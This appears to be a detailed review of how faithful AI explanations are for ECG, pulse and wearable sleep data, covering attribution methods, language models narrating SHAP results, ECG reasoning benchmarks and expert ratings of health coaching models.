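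### Why signals are harder than tables

Unlike the two features in the worked example, the samples in a signal are not separate facts about the patient, because neighbouring samples are nearly equal and each heartbeat resembles the next. Suppose an ECG has two beats with an elevated ST segment, and either beat alone would raise the model's probability of a heart attack from 0.10 to 0.80. Occlusion gives both beats a score of zero, because hiding one leaves the other to keep the probability at 0.80. Shapley values give them 0.35 each. With ten such beats, each would get only 0.07, and a decisive finding would look minor at every beat. A researcher can avoid this by hiding the same part of every beat at once.

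Hiding part of a signal also creates a new signal. If a researcher replaces the P waves of a healthy ECG with a flat line, the ECG resembles atrial fibrillation. The model may then properly assign a higher risk, which reveals little about how it processed the original.

The same problem affects deletion tests, which are commonly used to check attributions. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring points first, replacing each with a value such as zero, and tracks how quickly the model's probability falls. The test is then repeated starting from the lowest-scoring points. If the attribution is good, the probability drops steeply in the first run and stays flat in the second. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, ran such tests with two network designs on four time-series datasets, none of them medical. The tests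 worked well for some classes and poorly for others. Their explanation is that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one class, so that deleting "important" points strengthens the prediction of that class. The replacement strategies that worked best overall often had the largest gaps between classes.

An average score can hide a difference between classes. The test score runs from −1 to 1, and an attribution that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other averages 0.5, which looks acceptable. Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap, which lowers the score in this case to 0. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also uses synthetic signals, in which the researchers placed the informative points themselves and so know where they are.

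Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients raises a similar difficulty. *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a large ECG model, uses an ECG of all zeros as the baseline. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, object that no state of the body produces such a recording, and that cardiologists compare an ECG with a resting one. They used an ECG recorded while the person was sitting as the baseline and shifted it in time to line up with the recording being explained.

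Getnet and colleagues tested this on a network that recognised seven activities, such as walking and running, from the wireless ECGs of 54 people. Scores were highest around the P and T waves and low at the QRS complexes. The researchers find this plausible because exercise changes the P and T waves most. But the formula multiplies by *x* − *x′*, the difference between the active and resting ECGs, so the score is near zero wherever the two coincide, however sensitive the network is there. With a baseline of zeros, the same multiplication favours the tallest peaks.

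Even a correct score shows only which parts of the signal affected the model's answer. The high scores in this experiment could reflect the shape of the waves or just the heart rate, because a faster rate moves the P and T waves away from their positions in the resting ECG. A score for each time point can't represent a width, a slope or the interval between two events, and many ECG diagnoses depend on these measurements.

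### Testing the maps

In a randomised-model check, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the attribution map again. If the map barely changes, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to these methods, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

Grad-CAM passed this check in Tahsin and colleagues' study of 928 ECG images. The correlation between the trained and random maps was −0.038, and the brightest fifths of the two maps had an overlap of 0.139, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance. Most of the colour in the heatmaps also fell on the ECG trace, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on the waveform rather than the page layout.

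Tahsin and colleagues' own masking test makes this doubtful. Hiding the centre of the image cut the network's confidence by 0.599 on average, and hiding the borders cut it by 0.559. Either the network was using the borders, or masking any part of the image made it so unfamiliar that the network's confidence collapsed. They acknowledge that the broader image structure may have contributed.

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Beyond Local Inspection*. They trained four convolutional networks on 12-lead hospital ECGs, one for each of four conditions, and applied 13 gradient-based explanation methods to the correctly detected cases. For each condition, they marked the part of the heartbeat that doctors should examine according to clinical guidelines, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside it.

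| Method | Atrioventricular block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSHAP | 58.3% | 14.7% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |

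DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through each layer of the network to the input. The SIGN version of LRP uses only whether each input value is positive or negative, so tall peaks don't get higher relevance scores just because they are tall.

Most of the methods did very well when the important region was the tall QRS complex but badly when it was the low ST segment, where the signs of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) appear. Integrated gradients scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with signal height. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores in at least one condition.

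These figures measure plausibility. A network could detect ischaemia from the T wave, in which case a faithful map would ignore the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge this. The disagreement between methods is still a serious problem, because the two LRP rows come from the same network and recordings. A developer who tries several methods and publishes the most convincing heatmap has selected it for plausibility, and a cardiologist who sees only that heatmap cannot tell that this happened.

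All of these tests used classifiers, mostly convolutional networks. They don't establish how the methods perform on a language model that reads ECGs.

### When a language model writes the report

In a common design, a classifier makes the diagnosis, an attribution method explains it, and a language model turns the result into prose. Researchers can test the classifier in the usual way, but the language model's only information about the diagnosis is what the prompt contains.

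*Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (Vuong, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for 12-lead hospital ECGs. ResNet-50 classifies a picture of the ECG, and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then receives the picture, the heatmap, the class probabilities and a guide to ECG interpretation distilled from textbooks. The prompt instructs Gemini to treat the heatmap as the main evidence.

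The text can easily diverge from the heatmap. A bright patch on lead V2 doesn't specify ST elevation, so Gemini has to supply the finding itself, and it can take the standard wording from the guide, which is identical for every patient. The classifier can also be wrong. ResNet-50 found only 44% of infarctions in the test that Vuong and colleagues used to choose it, so Gemini would often be writing up misleading probabilities.

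The guide raised the reports' BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference diagnoses, from 0.818 to 0.953. But this score covered only the one-line impression, not the separate field listing leads, features and reasons. Two language-model judges preferred the reports written with the guide, in 62% and 76% of comparisons. None of these figures measures whether the text matches the heatmap, so the guide may well have made the reports sound more like cardiology reports without making them more faithful to the classifier.

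Huh, Noh and colleagues (2026) use no attribution method in *Multimodal PPG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*. Their network classifies short pulse recordings from finger probes on patients under anaesthesia, and marks the stretch it considers abnormal. It learned to mark these stretches from labelled examples, so the marking is a second prediction and doesn't explain the classification. Gemini Flash then writes a report from the probabilities, the marked plot, heart-rate variability, the patient's clinical details, guideline extracts and a summary of similar patients.

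Some of this evidence played no part in the classification. One example report states that atrial fibrillation was a significant outcome in 45.6% of similar instances. The system picks these instances from a training set of 22 patients, using clinical details such as age and blood potassium. The classifier never receives the percentage, so it is not a reason for the diagnosis even if it is accurate. About a quarter of the segments that the network labelled as atrial fibrillation were something else, and in those cases Gemini would be justifying a false finding. The test set came from five patients, and no cardiologists formally evaluated the reports.

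### How accurately do language models narrate SHAP?

SHAP tables are easier to check than heatmaps, because each feature has a value, a direction and a rank. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three most important SHAP features for 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs, school and law school. The data are not medical, but a language model that explains SHAP results for medical predictions has the same task.

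| Narrating model | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Errors in direction matter most to a reader because they present evidence against a diagnosis as evidence for it. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives and about 64% of GPT-4o mini's would contain at least one feature with its direction reversed.

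In 86% of the reversals, the narrator presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. When all three top features pointed towards a student passing, the two Mistral models invented reasons for failure, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past. *How good is my story?* (2024) had already found that narrators given deliberately altered SHAP tables also tended to err towards the more intuitive story.

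This error is bad for medicine because attribution is most useful when a classifier has learned something odd. Suppose a classifier treats a fast pulse as evidence against atrial fibrillation because most of the fast pulses in its training data came from people exercising. A SHAP table would expose the mistake, but a narrator that "corrects" the sign would hide it by producing an explanation that any doctor would accept.

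Narrators also cite information that the classifier never used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of its narratives for students in poor health, even though the prompt stated that the classifier did not use it. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome. The clinical details in Huh and colleagues' prompt could lead a narrator to make the same mistake with any detail that looks relevant.

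Checking the text against the table removes most of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 SHAP narratives, about 30 of which contained an error. Twenty of the 100 were about diabetes and 20 were about stroke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each claim, ordinary code compared it with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the narratives that failed. After two rounds, three narratives still had errors, including one about diabetes and none about stroke. With more detailed correction instructions, eight or nine still had errors.

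Some other measures reveal less than they seem to. The narratives in *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, mentioned features that account for 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution. This figure measures only coverage, so a narrative could reverse the direction of every feature's effect without lowering it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a narrative helps people predict a model's behaviour, using two language models in place of human readers. The two language models predicted correctly 57.9% of the time with SHAP and a narrative and 53.3% with SHAP alone, a difference too small to show clearly that the narrative helped. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 47% of the time.

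He and Martens' check works because code can compare the entries in a SHAP table with the text, but a Grad-CAM heatmap has no such entries. To check Vuong and colleagues' reports in the same way, someone would first have to convert each heatmap into a list of leads and segments with scores, and the heatmap's grid of 49 cells is too coarse for most findings a cardiologist would name.

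## When a model explains an ECG, are the findings it cites really there?

Code can check a narrative about SHAP scores against the table of scores it describes. When a language model reads an ECG itself and writes its own reasons, there is no such table, so a checker has to go back to the recording and, for example, measure the QRS complex if the model cites a wide one. Researchers have now done this on a large scale for ten-second, 12-lead hospital ECGs and found that models often cite findings the recording does not contain.

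### Explanations written from the answer

Hospital archives hold many ECGs labeled with a diagnosis, but very few with a cardiologist's written reasoning. Developers who want a model to explain itself therefore usually have another language model write the explanations for the training set. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, trace many ungrounded reasons to this practice. For example, Llama 3 70B wrote the training examples for PULSE, a 7-billion-parameter ECG model, without receiving the ECG signals.

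Suppose a recording is labeled "left bundle branch block". The writing model has learned from textbooks that this condition produces wide QRS complexes and notched R waves, so it mentions both. If this patient's R waves have no notch, the training example is false. A model trained on thousands of such examples learns to mention the notch whenever it suspects the diagnosis. For two other ECG models, GEM and ECG-R1, developers added measurements that separate software took from the signal, which should reduce this kind of error.

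The training set for *OpenTSLM* is a less extreme case, because GPT-4o received a plot of each ECG along with the question and the correct answer. The prompt required it to give the answer only in the last sentence and never to express uncertainty. When GPT-4o had the plots but not the answers, it got only 33% of the ECG questions right. It therefore wrote confident explanations for about 159,000 training questions about ECGs that it mostly could not read, and putting the answer last makes it seem to follow from the findings. OpenTSLM's developers reviewed a sample by hand and acknowledge that curated data would probably produce better explanations.

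One of the paper's examples shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee an explanation that supports it. The question was whether the duration of the P wave was above or within the normal range. A small version of OpenTSLM wrote a paragraph concluding that it was within the normal range, then answered "none". The reference answer was also "none", so the example appears in the paper as a correct prediction.

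Evaluation often fails to catch findings that aren't in the ECG. Usually, a language model judge compares the new explanation with a reference explanation, also written by a language model. The judge doesn't receive the ECG, so if both explanations mention a notch that isn't there, it counts the notch as correct.

### Nineteen questions about one ECG

Oh and colleagues used measurements instead of a judge. Their software finds the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in each lead, measures intervals and heights, and turns the numbers into findings. For example, it counts the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) as prolonged if it exceeds 200 milliseconds in most beats. Logic diagrams approved by three specialists in internal medicine then connect the findings to 17 diagnoses.

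The benchmark contains 6,443 cases from two public collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. The diagnosis is present in just under half. The specialists checked 147 cases, one for each route through the diagrams in each collection, and the researchers reviewed the rest under the specialists' supervision.

Each case begins with a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. Whatever the model answers, it then works through a loop of four steps for every finding that the diagnosis requires. In left bundle branch block, the electrical signal can't take its usual path to the left ventricle, which therefore activates late. One route to the diagnosis needs four findings, beginning with a prolonged QRS complex:

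1. The model chooses which criterion to check. The right choice is the duration of the QRS complex.
2. It says whether the finding is present in this ECG.
3. It shows where the evidence is. For this finding, it picks a stretch of the recording that contains a QRS complex and then a range for the duration, such as 140 to 150 milliseconds.
4. It decides whether the diagnosis is now established. The right answer is that further findings are required, because other conditions also widen the QRS complex.

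The loop then repeats for dominant S waves (the downward part of the QRS complex after the R peak) in leads V1 and V2, for upright QRS complexes without Q waves in the leads facing the heart's left side, and for notched R waves in those leads. The model also has to name the leads that show the notches. It should confirm the diagnosis only after the fourth finding. This route has 19 questions, not counting the opening one, and a chain counts as complete only if every answer is right. A model that got each question right 90% of the time would complete it in about 14% of cases. Most routes are shorter, and the average case has about 11 questions.

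None of the 19 model versions tested completed more than 7% of the chains in either collection. Random answers complete about 0.2%. Gemini 3 Flash did best on PTB-XL, with 6.8%, and the version of ECG-R1 trained with reinforcement learning did best on MIMIC-IV-ECG, with 6.1%. GPT-5.2 completed 6.3% on PTB-XL and 5.6% on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

To check that the questions could be answered from the printed ECG, Oh and colleagues also gave the 147 sampled cases to a general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist. The general practitioner completed 56% of the PTB-XL chains and 51% of the MIMIC-IV-ECG chains, and the specialist completed 71% and 76%. Three models completed between 2.7% and 8.2% on the same cases. The table shows where the models failed, giving their accuracy on the individual questions for the PTB-XL cases.

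| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | ECG-R1 | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion should be checked? | 96.2% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 61.0% | 73.1% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Which leads show it? | 68.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Which stretch of the recording shows it? | 53.3% | 25.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Which range is the measurement in? | 36.4% | 29.9% | 95.3% | 100% |
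| Is the diagnosis established? | 67.0% | 35.7% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash identified which findings to look for almost as well as the doctors did, but it was only slightly better than chance at identifying whether a finding was present. ECG-R1 was better at this, but when it had to choose which of four stretches of the recording showed the finding, it was right about a quarter of the time, roughly the same as guessing. So when ECG-R1 correctly answers that the QRS complex is prolonged, its answer is weak evidence that it has located and measured a QRS complex.

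The physicians' answers also ease a doubt about the software's precision. The software found nearly every wave on a separate annotated database, but that test accepted any boundary within 150 milliseconds of the expert's, which is longer than a normal QRS complex. Passing it doesn't establish that the software can tell 135 milliseconds from 145. However, the two physicians, who never saw the software's output, chose the same range as it did for 93% to 100% of the measurement questions.

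### Taking the ECG away

Oh and colleagues also ran two perturbation tests on GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They withheld the ECG in one test and replaced it with an ECG from a patient with a different diagnosis in the other.

Accuracy on the opening question was between 58% and 86% with the right ECG and fell to between 50% and 56% without it, about what guessing would give. These models therefore do use the recording to answer that question. The ECG-specific models scored highest here, and ECG-R1 had an advantage because its training included recordings from both collections.

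Progress through the four steps changed little by comparison. The researchers score this progress from 0 to 4 for each finding, and the three models kept between 72% and 91% of their score without the right ECG. On PTB-XL, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 2.08 to 1.88 when it had no ECG.

The scoring partly explains this. The first of the four points is for choosing the criterion, which takes medical knowledge but no ECG. If Gemini 3 Flash earned that point about 96% of the time both with and without the ECG, the rest of its score fell from about 1.1 to 0.9. Much of what remained could come from the yes-or-no question, which a guess gets right half the time. So the models got so little out of the ECG's details that removing it could not lower their scores much. The result doesn't mean that they read the details well and then ignored them.

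The number of completed chains is more worrying for Gemini 3 Flash. It completed 6.8% of the PTB-XL chains with the right ECG and 5.4% with another patient's. Some of those 5.4% were probably correct because the diagnosis is absent in about half the cases and an unrelated ECG will often lack the same findings. Even so, a completed chain from this model is very weak evidence that it used the patient's recording. ECG-R1 depended more on the right ECG, completing 6.4% of chains with it, 3.4% with another patient's and 0.4% with none.

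### Answer formats and textbook cases

Some of the models' failures have more to do with the test format than with ECGs. Oh and colleagues gave each model the complete, correct reasoning for a case and asked only for the final decision. On PTB-XL, Hulu-Med 32B, a general medical model, improved from 57% on the opening question to 99%. ECG-R1 fell from 86% to 23% because it kept choosing "further findings are required" when it already had every finding. When the only options were "yes" and "no", it was right about 90% of the time. The researchers think that training on a narrow range of instructions left it unable to handle an unfamiliar option.

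This accounts for much of ECG-R1's poor result on the last row of the table, but not for its low completion rate. Under a more lenient scoring rule, a model that decides prematurely isn't penalized but gets the right answer and continues. This raised ECG-R1's score on PTB-XL only from 6.4% to 6.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, rose to 11.3%. The multiple-choice options weren't the main obstacle either, since three models completed slightly fewer chains when they had to state the time segment or the measurement in their own words.

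The cases were easier than those in ordinary practice. Oh and colleagues kept only recordings where their software agreed with the original label. They removed noisy ECGs, patients with several conditions at once, and borderline values such as a PR interval of 205 milliseconds. They describe the benchmark as a test of minimum competence, and it can't show whether a model would admit to being unsure. The scoring, however, is stricter than ordinary practice. An experienced doctor may confirm a diagnosis from one very clear finding and skip the rest, which the exam counts as a failure. The doctors' own rates of 51% to 76% suggest how strict the scoring is, so the gap between doctors and models is more informative than the 7% alone.

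The exam also tests models only on findings they are asked about. A model that can't find a notch when asked is unlikely to be reliable when it mentions one unprompted, but the exam doesn't measure how often models mention notches that aren't there.

### Checking the model's own sentences

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* describes ECG_ReasonEval, a method for checking a model's written explanations. It splits an explanation such as "the RR intervals are irregularly irregular, which implies atrial fibrillation" into two claims. The perception claim is that the RR intervals in this recording are irregular, and the deduction claim is that irregular RR intervals point to atrial fibrillation.

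To check perception, which here means the same as groundedness, Claude Opus 4.5 extracts each finding from the text and writes Python code that tests for it in the signal. Separate segmentation software supplies the wave boundaries. The code marks each finding as true or false.

To check deduction, the method removes every mention of the diagnosis from the text. It then searches a database of diagnostic criteria, compiled from four cardiology and medical reference sites, for the entries closest in meaning to the remaining text. The score is the share of these entries that belong to the patient's true diagnosis.

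The developers tested the perception check on 1,000 ECGs with cardiologists' notes, using a tenth to tune the method. In the rest, the check confirmed 83% of the findings, and 67% of the notes had every finding confirmed. The developers then reversed the findings in the notes, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression". Only 12% of the reversed notes had every finding confirmed. To test deduction, three physicians wrote their own criteria for each diagnosis. The closest database entry was for the right diagnosis about 80% of the time, including for the two physicians whose criteria were not used in tuning.

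Physicians also reviewed failures from the tuning set, in which the code had rejected something a cardiologist wrote. The segmentation software was at fault in 63% of the failures. In 17% of the failures, the reviewers agreed unanimously that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. For example, one note recorded a short PR interval that the reviewers found normal. If about a third of all notes fail, such errors affect roughly one note in eighteen. Any comparison between a model and a clinical note therefore has some error on both sides.

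The developers tested five versions of four models on four tasks, each with between eight and several dozen possible diagnoses or descriptions. One of them, QoQ-Med, is a medical model that accepts ECGs along with scans and text. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the tasks.

| Source of the text | Findings confirmed | Texts with every finding confirmed | Deduction score (0 to 1) | Correct final answers |
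|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 0.07–0.21 | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 0.08–0.19 | 8–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, raw numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 0.09–0.22 | 14–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plotted ECG | 52–59% | 3–6% | 0.20–0.25 | 20–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plotted ECG | 63–67% | 15–16% | 0.27–0.48 | 28–39% |
| Physicians | 83% | 67% | 0.75–0.78 | not tested |

The models look worst in the column for complete texts, but that score depends on how much they write. If each finding had a 65% chance of passing, all five findings in a text would pass only 12% of the time. The share of individual findings that pass is a fairer comparison. About a third to a half of the models' findings failed, against 17% of those in cardiologists' notes. Some of the failed findings will have been real, since the segmentation software makes mistakes. But it also makes mistakes when checking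 the cardiologists' notes, so these errors can't easily explain the difference.

Claude's advantage with plotted ECGs came from deduction. On three of the four tasks, the code confirmed more of the findings Claude made from raw numbers than of those it made from plots, so the plots apparently helped Claude more with reaching the right diagnosis than with describing the trace.

In one case, Claude received a plotted ECG and correctly diagnosed a myocardial infarction. It cited deep Q waves and "deep QS complexes" as reasons. A Q wave is a downward deflection at the start of the QRS complex, and in a QS complex the whole deflection points down. Both are textbook signs of dead heart muscle, but neither was in the recording. A doctor who read only the text would find nothing wrong with it, even if they knew the true diagnosis. Because the text named the diagnosis before the findings, the developers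 infer that the model decided first and made up the justification afterwards. The missing Q waves show that the explanation was ungrounded, but they don't show whether the model worked in that order.

OpenTSLM made the opposite mistake on another patient. It correctly reported inverted T waves but didn't recognise that, together with high QRS voltage, they could indicate a thickened left ventricle. This explanation is less dangerous than Claude's, because a doctor can draw a better conclusion from the accurate finding. If the finding is invented, the doctor has to reread the whole ECG to discover that.

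Across the models, final accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with deduction and 0.18 with perception. The developers conclude that accurate answers don't imply sound reasoning about the signal. The low correlation with perception does suggest that improving a model's accuracy won't automatically make the findings it cites real. But deduction is scored against the true diagnosis, so a text that argues well for the wrong diagnosis gets a low score, and this scoring method produces part of the 0.70 correlation. With five model versions and four tasks, the correlations also probably rest on about 20 points, too few to estimate a value as small as 0.18 precisely. Nor does the study show that a highly accurate model can cite false findings just as often, because no model in it got more than 39% of the answers right.

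### What cardiologists' ratings measure

OpenTSLM's developers had reported a much better result. Five cardiologists rated 84 explanations written by the developers' 3-billion-parameter model, two for each type of ECG question, and at least two cardiologists rated each explanation. The cardiologists judged 92.9% of the interpretations correct or partly correct. They rated 65.5% of explanations positively for recognising ECG patterns, 62.5% for reasoning and 85.1% for using the patient's context.

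The same model answered only 46% of the test questions correctly. If the 84 explanations were typical, many that the cardiologists at least partly accepted led to a wrong answer. ECG_ReasonEval confirmed between 52% and 62% of OpenTSLM's findings, close to the 65.5% for pattern recognition and far below 92.9%. Several people worked on both studies, so bias against OpenTSLM is unlikely to explain the lower figures. In Oh and colleagues' exam, OpenTSLM completed fewer than 1% of the chains. However, small models often gave irrelevant or repetitive replies to the sequence of questions, so that result is weak evidence about the explanations OpenTSLM normally writes.

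The difference between 92.9% and 65.5% comes largely from counting partly correct interpretations, and the rating form made it easy to give partial credit. To rate pattern recognition, cardiologists chose "yes", "some but not all" or "none identified" for whether the model had identified the relevant features. These options let them report features the model had missed but not features it had invented. A cardiologist who noticed an invented Q wave beside a correctly described rhythm could reasonably have ticked "some but not all".

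The high score for context is even weaker evidence that the model read the signal. It was given for taking account of the patient's age, the recording conditions and any artifacts, all of which the prompt supplies as text. In the four ECG examples that OpenTSLM's developers publish, the prompt lists the same baseline drift, noise, electrode artifacts, extra beats and pacemaker each time, and the explanations repeat much of the list, which a model could do without using the signal.

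Many of the statements in these explanations would also be true of most patients. One explanation calls the PR interval consistent and places it within "the normal range of 120 to 200 milliseconds", which gives the textbook limits but no measurement. That statement is correct for any patient with a normal PR interval, even if the model didn't use the recording. ECG_ReasonEval has the same weakness and would give the sentence full credit. Both methods would be more informative if researchers also checked each explanation against another patient's ECG, because a finding that passes about as often on the wrong recording as on the right one provides no information specific to the patient.

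Some cardiologists also gave higher ratings than others in all three areas. Moderate disagreements were most common on the quality of the reasoning, though few explanations received completely opposite verdicts. Ratings like these measure something between groundedness and plausibility. They can show whether a doctor would object to a text, but they can't support the developers' description of the explanations as "a transparent window into the model's reasoning", because a cardiologist can't tell from the text and the trace what produced the answer.

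### Newer models

Most results for later models concern accuracy, not the reasons the models give. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* found that ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of the general models it tested but fell below expert standard. PULSE did slightly better than ChatGPT-5 overall. *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August, drew that conclusion from 599 cases.

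*Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, published in April 2026, addresses grounding more directly because it scored separate findings instead of diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.3, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ERNIE 5.0 each read 13 hospital ECGs five times. Their accuracy across six kinds of finding ranged from 52% to 65%. They did best on QRS duration, at 66% to 91%, and worst on the ST segment and T wave, at 20% to 42%. Their heart rate estimates were off by 15 to 47 beats a minute on average, although heart rate is one of the easiest things to read from an ECG. Models that gave consistent answers between runs were not necessarily accurate, so a user can't rely on repeating the question to expose an error. Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the models, but errors on the ST segment could lead to missed heart attacks.

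In June, Mercor (2026), a company that supplies experts for training AI models, published an example in which the patient had acid reflux and a normal ECG. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reported ST elevation in every run. In two of five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also cited the de Winter pattern, a rare sign of a blocked coronary artery. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed an acute heart attack every time, and recommended blood thinners and an emergency transfer. This is a single case from a company's own test, and companies have reason to publish striking failures, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen. But they still occurred in models several versions newer than Claude Opus 4.5, which cited the missing Q waves. Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest model named in any of these tests, and nobody has yet published a check like ECG_ReasonEval on it or its successors.

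## How reliable are explanations of watch, ring and sleep data?

The software that checked ECG explanations could measure a PR interval and compare it with 200 milliseconds. Explanations of watch and ring data rarely contain claims that can be checked this way. Suppose a health app tells a user that she is tired because she has had too little deep sleep this week. The deep-sleep figures she can look up are only the watch's estimates, and nobody can find out how much deep sleep she really had. There is also no agreed number of minutes below which a person becomes tired.

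### Why these explanations are harder to check

The app's explanation is right only if the watch estimated her sleep correctly, the estimates fell this week, a fall of this size is unusual for her, and the fall caused her tiredness. Anyone with her data can check whether the estimates fell, but the other three claims are much harder to check.

Manufacturers generally don't publish the formulas behind figures such as sleep scores, and they can change those formulas in an update. Missing data is another problem. A watch records nothing while it charges, and software has to handle the missing hours somehow. In one experiment in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) filled the gaps with the median value for their training group. This is reasonable for statistical prediction, but it makes a missing night look like an ordinary one, and a language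 model could then describe a night that the watch never recorded.

Normal ranges also vary from person to person. Merrill and colleagues tested their agent, PHIA, on questions including "Is my resting heart rate of 52 healthy for my age?" A rate of 52 is ordinary for a trained cyclist, but a fall to 52 may be worth a doctor's attention in someone whose pulse has been around 70 for years.

Causes are the hardest thing to explain from wearable data. A sleep specialist in Cosentino and colleagues' study pointed out that napping may cause poor sleep at night or result from it, and that the data often can't show which. The data are also only weakly related to how people feel about their sleep. Specialised models trained to predict people's answers to sleep questionnaires from wearable data scored between 0.55 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Such data therefore usually don't support an app's confident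 explanation that this week's tiredness was caused by this week's sleep.

### Expert ratings of PH-LLM

PH-LLM is Cosentino and colleagues' Gemini-based coach, which Belyaeva and colleagues later described in *Nature Medicine*. It receives up to 30 days of daily figures, describes what they show, suggests possible causes and recommends what the person should do.

For the final evaluation, specialists in sleep medicine and athletic training wrote their own answers to 50 sleep cases and 50 fitness cases. They then rated three answers to each case, one by a colleague, one by PH-LLM and one by the untuned Gemini Ultra 1.0. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, such as whether it used the right data and whether it included made-up information. The raters saw the case's charts and tables as well as the text, so they could check a statement such as "your bedtime moved later" against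 the recorded data, but not whether that data matched the person's actual sleep.

On sleep, PH-LLM averaged 4.61, compared with 4.75 for the human experts and 4.51 for untuned Gemini. On fitness, the model and the experts did not differ significantly. These are good results, but PH-LLM received the top score 73% of the time, and Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge that such high ratings made the answers hard to tell apart.

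The raters noticed invented details in some answers, but surprisingly, the rate did not differ significantly between the models and the human experts. Perhaps the experts did misquote the data about as often as the models. Or perhaps the raters did not compare every figure with the tables, in which case the similar rates are weak evidence of how well grounded PH-LLM's answers were.

In interviews, the experts described problems that an average score can hide. One said a good section would sometimes be followed by another that contradicted it. Another said the model had missed rises in resting heart rate that suggested a loss of fitness. A reader who sees only the text can't notice a missing finding, though they can spot a contradiction. The experts also found recommendations the hardest part to write and to judge. One thought another specialist could easily disagree with her own advice on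 time in bed.

### Code and captions

PHIA's answers are easier to check because the agent computes its numbers with code. Merrill and colleagues tested it on 4,000 factual questions, such as how many minutes of deep sleep a person averaged over two weeks, and software compared each answer with the correct value. PHIA got 84% right. Gemini Ultra 1.0, the model PHIA uses, got 74% right when it wrote code in a single attempt and 22% when it worked from the numbers as text. All the data came from four synthetic wearers.

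Answers to open-ended questions had to be rated by people. Twelve raters who knew wearable data well but had little experience of Python judged 83% of the answers acceptable or better. The researchers had Gemini Ultra translate the code into English so that the raters could understand it. The raters therefore judged one language model's description of another model's calculation, and the researchers acknowledge that the translation may have introduced errors.

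Seven data scientists reviewed the code behind a smaller set of answers. They rated PHIA's code higher overall than the single-attempt code, but there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the code used the right columns or dates. Column and date errors matter a great deal for an explanation, because code that averages the wrong two weeks still runs without an error message and returns a believable number.

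Raters also seem to give answers credit for including numbers. PHIA and the single-attempt version got nearly the same scores for personalization, and one rater explained that any answer with "numerical insights" counted as personal. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to feel more awake. PHIA calculates that she sleeps 7.4 hours on average but less than 7 hours on 30% of nights, and suggests that she may benefit from more sleep. Anyone can rerun the calculation, but it is a medical question whether the short nights are related to her tiredness, and Merrill and colleagues employed no health experts to judge the advice.

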